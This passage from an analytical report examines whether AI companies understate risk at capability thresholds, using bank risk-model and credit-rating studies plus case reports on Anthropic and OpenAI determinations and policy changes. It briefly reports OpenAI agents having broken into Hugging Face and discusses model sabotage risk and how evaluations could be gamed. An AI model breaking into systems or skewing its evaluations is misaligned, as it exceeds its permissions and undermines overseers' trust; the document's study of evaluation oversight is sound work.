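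Banks that were short of capital might also have had the models least prepared for the crisis. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks in that position averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks expecting to stay in the green zone. Adjusting for capital and for differences between banks and quarters reduces the gap to a little over one exception. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the yellow group had only 24 observations and a bank's past exceptions may be a sign of a bad model.

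The same data suggest that banks did not shade their estimates constantly. They averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, so in calm years they mostly overstated their trading risk. They may have done so partly to stay out of the yellow zone. An AI company's cautious estimates in a quiet year may therefore be a poor guide to what it would report when short of money or racing a rival.

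Banks also estimate the chance that each borrower will default within a year. From 2007, Germany let banks use these estimates to set their capital requirements for loans, but regulators had to approve the models for one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore affected its capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares these two sets of loans at the 45 banks that adopted the new system, using data from 2008 to 2012.

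| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks understated the default risk of loans when their estimates affected capital requirements, but their other estimates were about right or slightly too high. When two banks assessed the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower if it affected the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

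Banks charged more interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew more about the risk than they reported. A similar check on an AI company would compare its risk estimate with what it tells customers about the same AI capability.

Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk more for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. The researchers say their findings are not about outright fraud. One possible explanation is that lenders left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern without anyone deliberately entering a false number.

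### Different judgements of the same loan or bond

When several banks share one large loan, each makes its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter, using reports that 15 banks made to US regulators on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

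Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower, or roughly a tenth of the typical estimate. The pattern was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange. This is what we would expect if banks were shading their estimates, since more information about listed borrowers is public, which makes an unusually low estimate easier to challenge.

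The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times. It therefore can't be explained by lasting differences in attitude, such as some banks worrying less about risk and so holding little capital and honestly giving low estimates. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates the banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. But banks' estimates of how much they would lose after a default showed no link with their capital.

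Comparing banks' estimates can't show which is most accurate. Regulators who relied on such comparisons could also make the estimates less informative. Plosser and Santos warn that each bank might start to report what it expects the others to report, rather than what it believes.

Credit ratings allow a comparison between a formula's results and the decisions of people who can overrule it. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates its safety. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into pools called collateralised debt obligations and sold claims on them in slices. Losses reach the top slice last, so it can earn the highest rating, AAA. A larger AAA slice makes a deal more valuable to its seller. A seller's bank that disagreed with an agency could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

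Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the AAA share implied by one leading agency's model with the share that actually received the rating. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. The adjustment raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4% among the fifth of CDOs with the lowest share under the model, but there was almost no adjustment among the fifth with the highest.

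Good reasons to overrule a formula, such as the experience of a pool's managers or protections like insurance, didn't explain these adjustments, and pools with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA slices issued before April 2007 met the agency's published limit on the chance of default for that rating. Most met only the limit for the next rating down, AA. The ratings therefore looked better both because the agency's judgement was too generous and because it had relaxed its threshold without saying so.

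None of this proves that the analysts were dishonest. According to Griffin and Tang, the US securities regulator searched more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that the regulator had found no evidence of his agency lowering its standards to please issuers. But emails are unlikely to reveal motivated reasoning.

Two other comparisons suggest that incentives mattered. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions about the same CDO pools than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. Neither the delay between the two departments' reports nor changes in the pools' contents explained the difference. *Rating Shopping or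 Catering?* found that agencies adjusted ratings further upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Outside assessors of AI could face the same pressure if companies can choose among them.

### How well the methods fit AI

Researchers have far fewer AI determinations to study than loans or car inspections. If each of the twelve developers that METR counted assessed four models a year in three fields, they would make 144 determinations, many of them far from a threshold.

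Suppose a researcher finds 20 test scores very close to a threshold, where honest scores are equally likely to fall on either side. If evaluators move half of the scores that should be above the threshold to below it, as happened with the cars in New York, about 15 of the 20 will be below. Chance alone would put 15 or more there only about 2% of the time, so this result would be suspicious. But shading on this scale would produce such a lopsided result only about 60% of the time. If evaluators moved only one in ten of the scores that should be above the threshold, the researcher would need about 600 scores close to it for a good chance of detecting the shading.

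AI risk estimates are also much harder to compare with later losses. A trading desk finds out every day whether it has lost more than it predicted, and a lender finds out within a year whether a borrower has defaulted. An AI catastrophe should be rare even if a company has badly understated the risk, and safeguards may prevent it.

Researchers could instead check narrower claims about what a model can do. If a company reports that its model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, researchers could count an exception whenever a user or outside tester gets the model to do so within six months. They could then test whether companies have more exceptions when a launch is urgent or money is short, as Begley and colleagues did with banks. This would reveal mistakes about the model's abilities, but not about how much harm those abilities would cause. An honest company could also have exceptions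 if better elicitation techniques were discovered after its report.

Car inspections have exact limits, but most AI thresholds are open to interpretation, so shading AI risk estimates may not produce any bunching. Bunching is more likely at the numerical warning scores that some companies set in advance, such as OpenAI's indicative thresholds.

Researchers can also use warning scores to compare a company's final judgement with its own formula, as Griffin and Tang did with ratings. A company that sets its warning scores cautiously should often conclude that a model which reached one is still below the real threshold, so lenient decisions alone are weak evidence of shading. They would be stronger evidence if they became more common when crossing the threshold would be more expensive.

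AI has an advantage over finance because its measurements can be repeated. Nobody can rerun the 2008 crisis to check a bank's estimate, but a company can keep an exact copy of an AI model and let somebody else test it with the same elicitation methods. It would still be difficult to replicate the study by Plosser and Santos, which compared how up to 15 banks with different amounts of capital judged the same loans, because an AI model usually has one developer with a large stake in the estimate and perhaps a few outside assessors with limited access.

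### What a bunching test for AI would need

A bunching test on AI determinations would need records that published risk reports rarely contain:

- **Every score, including those from repeated and abandoned tests.** The final scores alone would hide selective follow-up, as they did at the European bank.
- **The threshold as it stood before testing, with the date of any change.** Otherwise, a company could move the threshold after seeing the score.
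- **Every model that staff assessed, including unreleased and intermediate versions.** If companies publish results only for models they release, a gap above the threshold might just mean that they held back the dangerous ones.
- **The noise in each test and the elicitation used.** Researchers could then put different tests on a common scale, such as the distance from the threshold divided by the typical variation between runs.
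- **The safeguards already in place.** Shading should be less common where a company has already met the requirements.

With these records, researchers could check whether scores cluster below thresholds that would trigger expensive safeguards, but not below other thresholds. They could also check whether scores from the same models quickly begin to cluster below a new threshold after a company changes it. Real improvements in safety would be unlikely to explain such a quick shift.

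Bunching in the scores of new models would be harder to interpret. A company might really have kept a model below the threshold, for instance by removing dangerous biology papers from its training data. Back-checks could distinguish this from shading, as they did in Gujarat.

Counting reruns may be more practical than looking for bunching. One assessment can involve many separate tests, so even a few models could provide a useful number of cases. Researchers would compare how often staff repeated a test after an unwelcome score and after a welcome one. For this, companies would have to log every run automatically, in a system that the people running the tests can't edit. A regulator or trusted outside group could combine the logs from several companies without publishing the dangerous details of the tests.

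## Case reports: how AI companies judged whether a threshold was crossed

Without logs of this kind, outsiders have to study AI companies' judgments about thresholds one at a time. A single case can rarely prove that a company shaded its estimate, but it can show what the company stood to lose by crossing the threshold and whether its mistakes all favoured the same answer.

Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic, because it publishes the most detail. This may make its record look worse than it is. For instance, critics could attack its staff survey because Anthropic had published the staff's initial answers. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, critics could object to the missing report but had no threshold decision to examine. A company that published nothing could bias every estimate without ever appearing on a list of doubtful cases.

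### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under the policy then in force, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". One internal team tested the model, another criticised the first team's report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

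To rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had planned to use tests that the model would have to pass before it could plausibly do a junior researcher's job. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them, as Anthropic reported in the model's system card.

| Task | Line set by Anthropic | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100-fold | 427-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
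| Small research projects | Score of 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex checks | 66% |

Passing these tests didn't show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. They involve short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher has to manage weeks of ambiguous work. But Anthropic could no longer use the tests to conclude that the model was below the threshold, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

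The main question was whether, within three months and with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the five who gave the last two answers had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with them, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

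The most detailed criticism comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR saw the questions under a confidentiality agreement. One of its more serious objections was that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and 49% would have had to choose the same option. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting staff write any percentage.

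Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, an analysis for his AI newsletter, argued that ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold means more than finding it unlikely, and that a 10% chance of a crossing should be enough to require the safeguards.

METR also criticised the survey's framing. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the AI Safety Level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". So staff knew what their answers might trigger and which answer their employer expected. For comparison, the forensic experts described earlier gave different scores after just 15 minutes with a lawyer who seemed to represent one side.

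Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, which can distort the result. Suppose that four of the sixteen really think the model can replace a junior researcher and twelve don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up only with those six, it corrects the three mistakes and reports three yeses. The true number is four, but the company never followed up with the fourth person, who had answered no by mistake.

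Selective follow-up can therefore hide some real yeses, but it can't by itself reduce five yeses to zero. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It rated the problem as minor because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

In fact, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". So after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR's original review listed it as a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from an updated version, which assumed that Anthropic would make this correction and one other. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the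 scaffolding, but Anthropic's Risk Report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger.

Anthropic's choice of respondents probably lowered the estimate too. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles. This was reasonable because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but Anthropic acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. Opus 4.6 had achieved its 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, compared with 190-fold with the standard one. Respondents who hadn't seen the better scaffold may have underestimated what three months of improvements could do.

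Nearly all of these flaws made the model look less capable. If carelessness alone had caused them, some should have made it look more capable. This suggests motivated reasoning, though haste may also have contributed. Anthropic disclosed that staff were under so much time pressure that they used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyse the results.

Deliberate shading is a less convincing explanation. If a model crossed the threshold, the policy required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a subjective determination, so C in the shading model was close to zero. Anthropic would also have had little reason to publish the first round of answers if it wanted to hide the staff's doubts.

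Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, who thought much more was at stake because Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. Staff may also have had their own reasons to give a reassuring answer. In the first part of his analysis, Mowshowitz quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

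Anthropic's wording became more confident between its two documents that month. In the system card, it described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". In the Risk Report, it wrote that the model was "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed for research in key fields, rated the risk as very low, and gave the survey result without the five initial answers. The Risk Report did consider a harder task, since automating a whole field's research takes more than replacing one junior employee. But Anthropic relied on largely the same evidence, and someone who read only the report's summary would not have known that the judgment had been a close one.

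METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated research in an important field. This suggests that Anthropic reached the right answer, but it doesn't show that the survey was a good method, because a survey designed to always produce a "no" would have reached the same answer.

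METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to rule out. If AI did all the experiments and engineering while people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without any model fully replacing the researchers.

### Novel weapons and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2, also came to depend on expert judgement. It covers a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July and on Claude Mythos 5.1 when it released that model later in the year.

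Mythos 5.1 showed considerable ability in the automated tests. One test required it to work out what makes certain RNA sequences effective and then design better ones. Its average scores beat at least three quarters of the 57 human participants, who were drawn from the leading specialists in the US job market, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat them all. In another test, it was better than a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic regards such skills as necessary for designing novel weapons but far from sufficient.

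Experts then worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the kind of rare insight a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

A third exercise was harder to interpret. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible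 without the model.

Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, someone looking for signs of danger could have given this result a lot of weight. A reader who wanted reassurance could reply that the task was defensive, the specialists weren't necessarily world leaders, and they still noticed problems the model missed. Anthropic based its verdict on the model's weaknesses, including poor strategic judgement, few original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

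The tests may have understated the model's ability for two reasons. First, most of the people who worked with the model used an earlier version without its usual refusals, and Anthropic thinks some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. Second, the standard RNA test limited the model to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and also supplied reports on eight earlier attempts by another model. The experiment can't separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the reports. On the standard test, the model's average scores passed the lower of Anthropic's two lines for notable ability, the 75th percentile of the human participants, but not the higher one, the best participant's score. Better elicitation might have brought the model closer to the higher line.

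Anthropic changed the threshold between February and July, which complicates comparison with earlier determinations. In its June assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the "significantly help" of the February threshold, although the June statement doesn't specify the scale of the damage. Under the July text, the only question is whether a model can substitute for a scarce specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now ignores other ways AI could help build such weapons.

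The new wording may have let Anthropic avoid having to declare the threshold crossed, or it may describe the danger better, and the timing fits both explanations. Honest doubt still seems the best explanation for the verdict on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic published the evidence against its conclusion and kept the extra limits on sensitive biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

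At least one estimate in the February Risk Report was too low because of an honest error. The report rated the risk of known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", partly because automated filters were supposed to block dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not been running on its contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the new Risk Report.

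According to Webull, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there might be similar gaps elsewhere. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". An independent check of whether the filters were running probably would have prevented this mistake, but better incentives for the people who wrote the estimate would not have.

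Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would not release Model 2, a more capable internal model, but was not slowing development broadly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still have supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

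In the cheap-talk model, an admission of higher risk is more informative than a reassurance if the admission hurts the company. This admission may not have hurt much, since it didn't lead to a general slowdown. Mowshowitz also points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Without strict definitions, outsiders can't show that a rating is wrong, so k is small in both directions.

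For the AI research threshold, Anthropic had a new test to replace the ones that Opus 4.6 had passed. It measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

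A numerical threshold is better than a survey whose lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. But Anthropic had left out of the test the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Removing easy problems is a reasonable way to distinguish between strong models, but it also lowers every score. A company that kept replacing solved problems with harder ones could keep the threshold at 85% without any model ever reaching it.

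A model can also cross the threshold if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. This test is open to interpretation because the company has to decide what caused any speed-up. Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic believed AI had not caused the jump. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim because the evidence is in the company's research records and its staff's memories.

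The shading model offers another explanation for the difference that Zinner found between Anthropic's share prospectus, which declared the AI research threshold met, and its system card for Mythos 5.2, which did not. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so the company has more to lose by understating the risk there than in a system card. But investors may also like to hear that AI will soon speed up the company's research, so fear of lawsuits may not be the only reason the prospectus declared the threshold met.

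### Safeguards without proof

Companies have sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold when they weren't sure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft of the model and its use to make weapons. Anthropic described this as precautionary. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

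The evidence on whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 was uncertain. In a trial that Anthropic summarised in its February 2026 Risk Report, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for requiring ASL-3 was 2.8 times. Every plan written with the model's help still contained critical failures.

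Opus 4 was therefore below the line, but its score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The true score could have been anywhere from 50% to 76%, or about 2 to 3 times the internet-only group's score, a range that includes the line of 2.8. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42% with a margin of 11 points. Even the top of its range was only about 2.1 times the internet-only score, and Anthropic released it with ordinary protections. Both decisions follow the rule of adding the safeguards unless the evidence clearly puts the model below the line.

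OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions look like precaution, because a company overstating the danger to impress customers would have had little reason to admit that it lacked proof. Both companies may also have welcomed the publicity. Anthropic's decisions also show how the burden of proof can change. In 2025, it treated doubt about Opus 4 as a reason to activate the full safeguards. In 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, although the model was in a "gray zone", and that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although that judgement was "much less clear".

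In practice, the later decisions were less lenient than the verdicts suggest, because Anthropic added some protections anyway.

| Case | Verdict | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, help with known weapons | Not ruled out | Activated the full safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Not crossed | Wrote the sabotage report that crossing would have required |
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1, novel weapons | Not crossed | Limited access to sensitive biology research |
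| OpenAI's Astra, hacking | Not ruled out, later crossed | Paused some training and added monitoring |

Adding safeguards before a threshold is crossed reduces the incentive to shade the estimate, because the company has already done part of what crossing would require. But a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard more easily than one that its policy requires. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a more formal version, in which companies keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. Like the graded triggers discussed earlier, these levels would give a company less to gain from any single false report.

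Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic would probably rewrite or ignore a threshold that a harmless model had technically crossed, and would add safeguards to an obviously dangerous model that had technically stayed below one. He thinks its recent release decisions were good, but he would still rather companies honoured a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding excuses.

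### Whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access to the model to help them secure their software. Some people suspected that the warning was partly marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive.

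Anthropic's framework did not require this decision to limit access. In February, Anthropic had written that its policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability, even though Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the company's hacking tests. Anthropic therefore had no threshold to stay below and no formal finding to skew. It lost some sales by limiting access, but gained publicity and closer relationships with the organisations it chose.

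Outside evidence supports much of the warning. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out complete attacks on a network, though the institute assumed that only weak, unprotected networks would be at risk at first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to look for security flaws and fixed a record 423 in April. The figure covers all fixes that month, so it doesn't show how many flaws the model found.

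The best argument that Anthropic exaggerated comes from comparing Mythos Preview with its rivals. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, did slightly better in similar simulated attacks on a company's network, and that some smaller models were said to have comparable abilities. If so, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the restricted release suggested. But the comparison doesn't show that Mythos Preview was safe, since OpenAI may have been too relaxed, or the safeguards on GPT-5.5 may have been good enough to justify selling it.

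In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release could mean that the danger had never been so great, or that Anthropic needed the two months to build the safeguards and give others time to repair their software. The evidence indicates that the danger was real, though Anthropic may have made it sound more unusual than it was. It doesn't show that anyone inflated a test result.

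### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's determination that Astra had Critical hacking ability is the clearest case of a company declaring a threshold crossed even though this delayed training and brought heavy monitoring costs. It counts against the idea that AI companies always find a reason to stay below the threshold. But OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had declared Astra safe and the model had then caused another incident, executives would have faced much more blame than usual. In the shading model, the break-in raised k and reduced what OpenAI could gain from a low estimate. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had had no recent incident and a rival were about to release a better model.

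OpenAI also had some control over what a Critical rating would require, because it was still deciding which safeguards a Critical model needed while it assessed Astra. A company in this position can report the risk honestly and still limit the consequences by choosing safeguards it can put in place quickly. Reviewers who check only whether the risk estimate was distorted would miss this.

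## Testimony about pressure, and the dispute over removing the trigger

Only the people involved can describe the pressure they were under, though published documents can show which way a company's mistakes lean. The most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He cited this pressure as a reason to remove the policy's most demanding trigger, which called for a pause in AI development.

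### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his personal view of what would have happened if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds. One threshold was for substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and the other was for a dramatic speed-up of AI research.

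Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect the model against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years.

Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done Anthropic extreme damage, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to say that safeguards were on track. He also says he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

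He was well placed to know, since he advised the Responsible Scaling Officer during this period. But he doesn't describe a particular incident, name anyone who pushed for a lower estimate, or identify an estimate that changed. His testimony is good evidence that C, the shading model's term for the loss from crossing the threshold, was large, though much weaker evidence that anyone shaded an estimate.

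Admissions that embarrass the speaker's employer are usually more believable, but this one also supported a change that Karnofsky had been pushing for since February 2025, so he had a reason to emphasise the harm the trigger did. His assurance that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight than his description of the pressure, because someone who had sincerely reasoned their way to the convenient answer would give the same assurance, and the forensic experts described earlier rarely noticed their own bias.

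Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, partly supports his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Thomas as saying the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics", meaning it distorted what people were rewarded for and how they formed beliefs. Thomas had read drafts of the new policy and favoured it, so he isn't a fully independent witness.

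Neither account is much evidence about the survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which concerned a lower threshold. Anthropic had already accepted most of what crossing that threshold would require.

### Accounts from OpenAI

Former and current OpenAI staff have described pressure from launch dates. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to finish the tests, but agreed that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

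Most of the critics in that article were anonymous, and they didn't allege that anyone had changed a result. But a rushed test makes a low estimate more likely even if everyone involved is honest.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike complained about the company's priorities and his team's resources but didn't cite any particular risk estimate.

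The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. The lack of public complaints before then is therefore weak evidence that staff had nothing to complain about. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns. Whistleblower laws now also protect some employees.

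### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

The policy also had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund (2026), describes how it changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

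Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | Anthropic implies that it will pause, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic reports the risk and explains whether the benefits justify it |
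| Protection against state-backed theft | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must write a case that it has dealt with the risks | No separate threshold |
| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic can revise |
| Published assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

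Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It also promises to delay if all its rivals with such models can make such an argument about their own and Anthropic's precautions are weaker.

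Anthropic could avoid the first kind of delay by concluding that a rival is close behind, and the second by concluding that one rival's argument is weak. Outsiders would find either conclusion hard to check, because much of the relevant information is secret. The new policy therefore shifts some of the temptation to misreport from Anthropic's estimates of its own models to its assessments of rivals.

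### Whether the pause distorted estimates

Karnofsky starts from the premise that a very burdensome trigger distorts the estimate that sets it off, especially if the trigger applies to only one company. The shading model predicts this, and the studies of banks suggest something similar happens in finance.

One objection is that the trigger would have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed, because Anthropic could change its own policy. If a company can rewrite a commitment before it reports, honest reporting never has to hurt it more than the rewrite would. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic couldn't revise its policy whenever it liked, since this revision took a year of hard work. That delay would have put real pressure on Anthropic if a model had unexpectedly reached a high threshold. But Anthropic's leaders foresaw the problem and removed the pause before they had to declare that either threshold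 had been crossed.

Karnofsky doesn't think every trigger is harmful. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. This work needed help from busy people in many departments, and he doubts it would have gone so well without a publicly declared goal.

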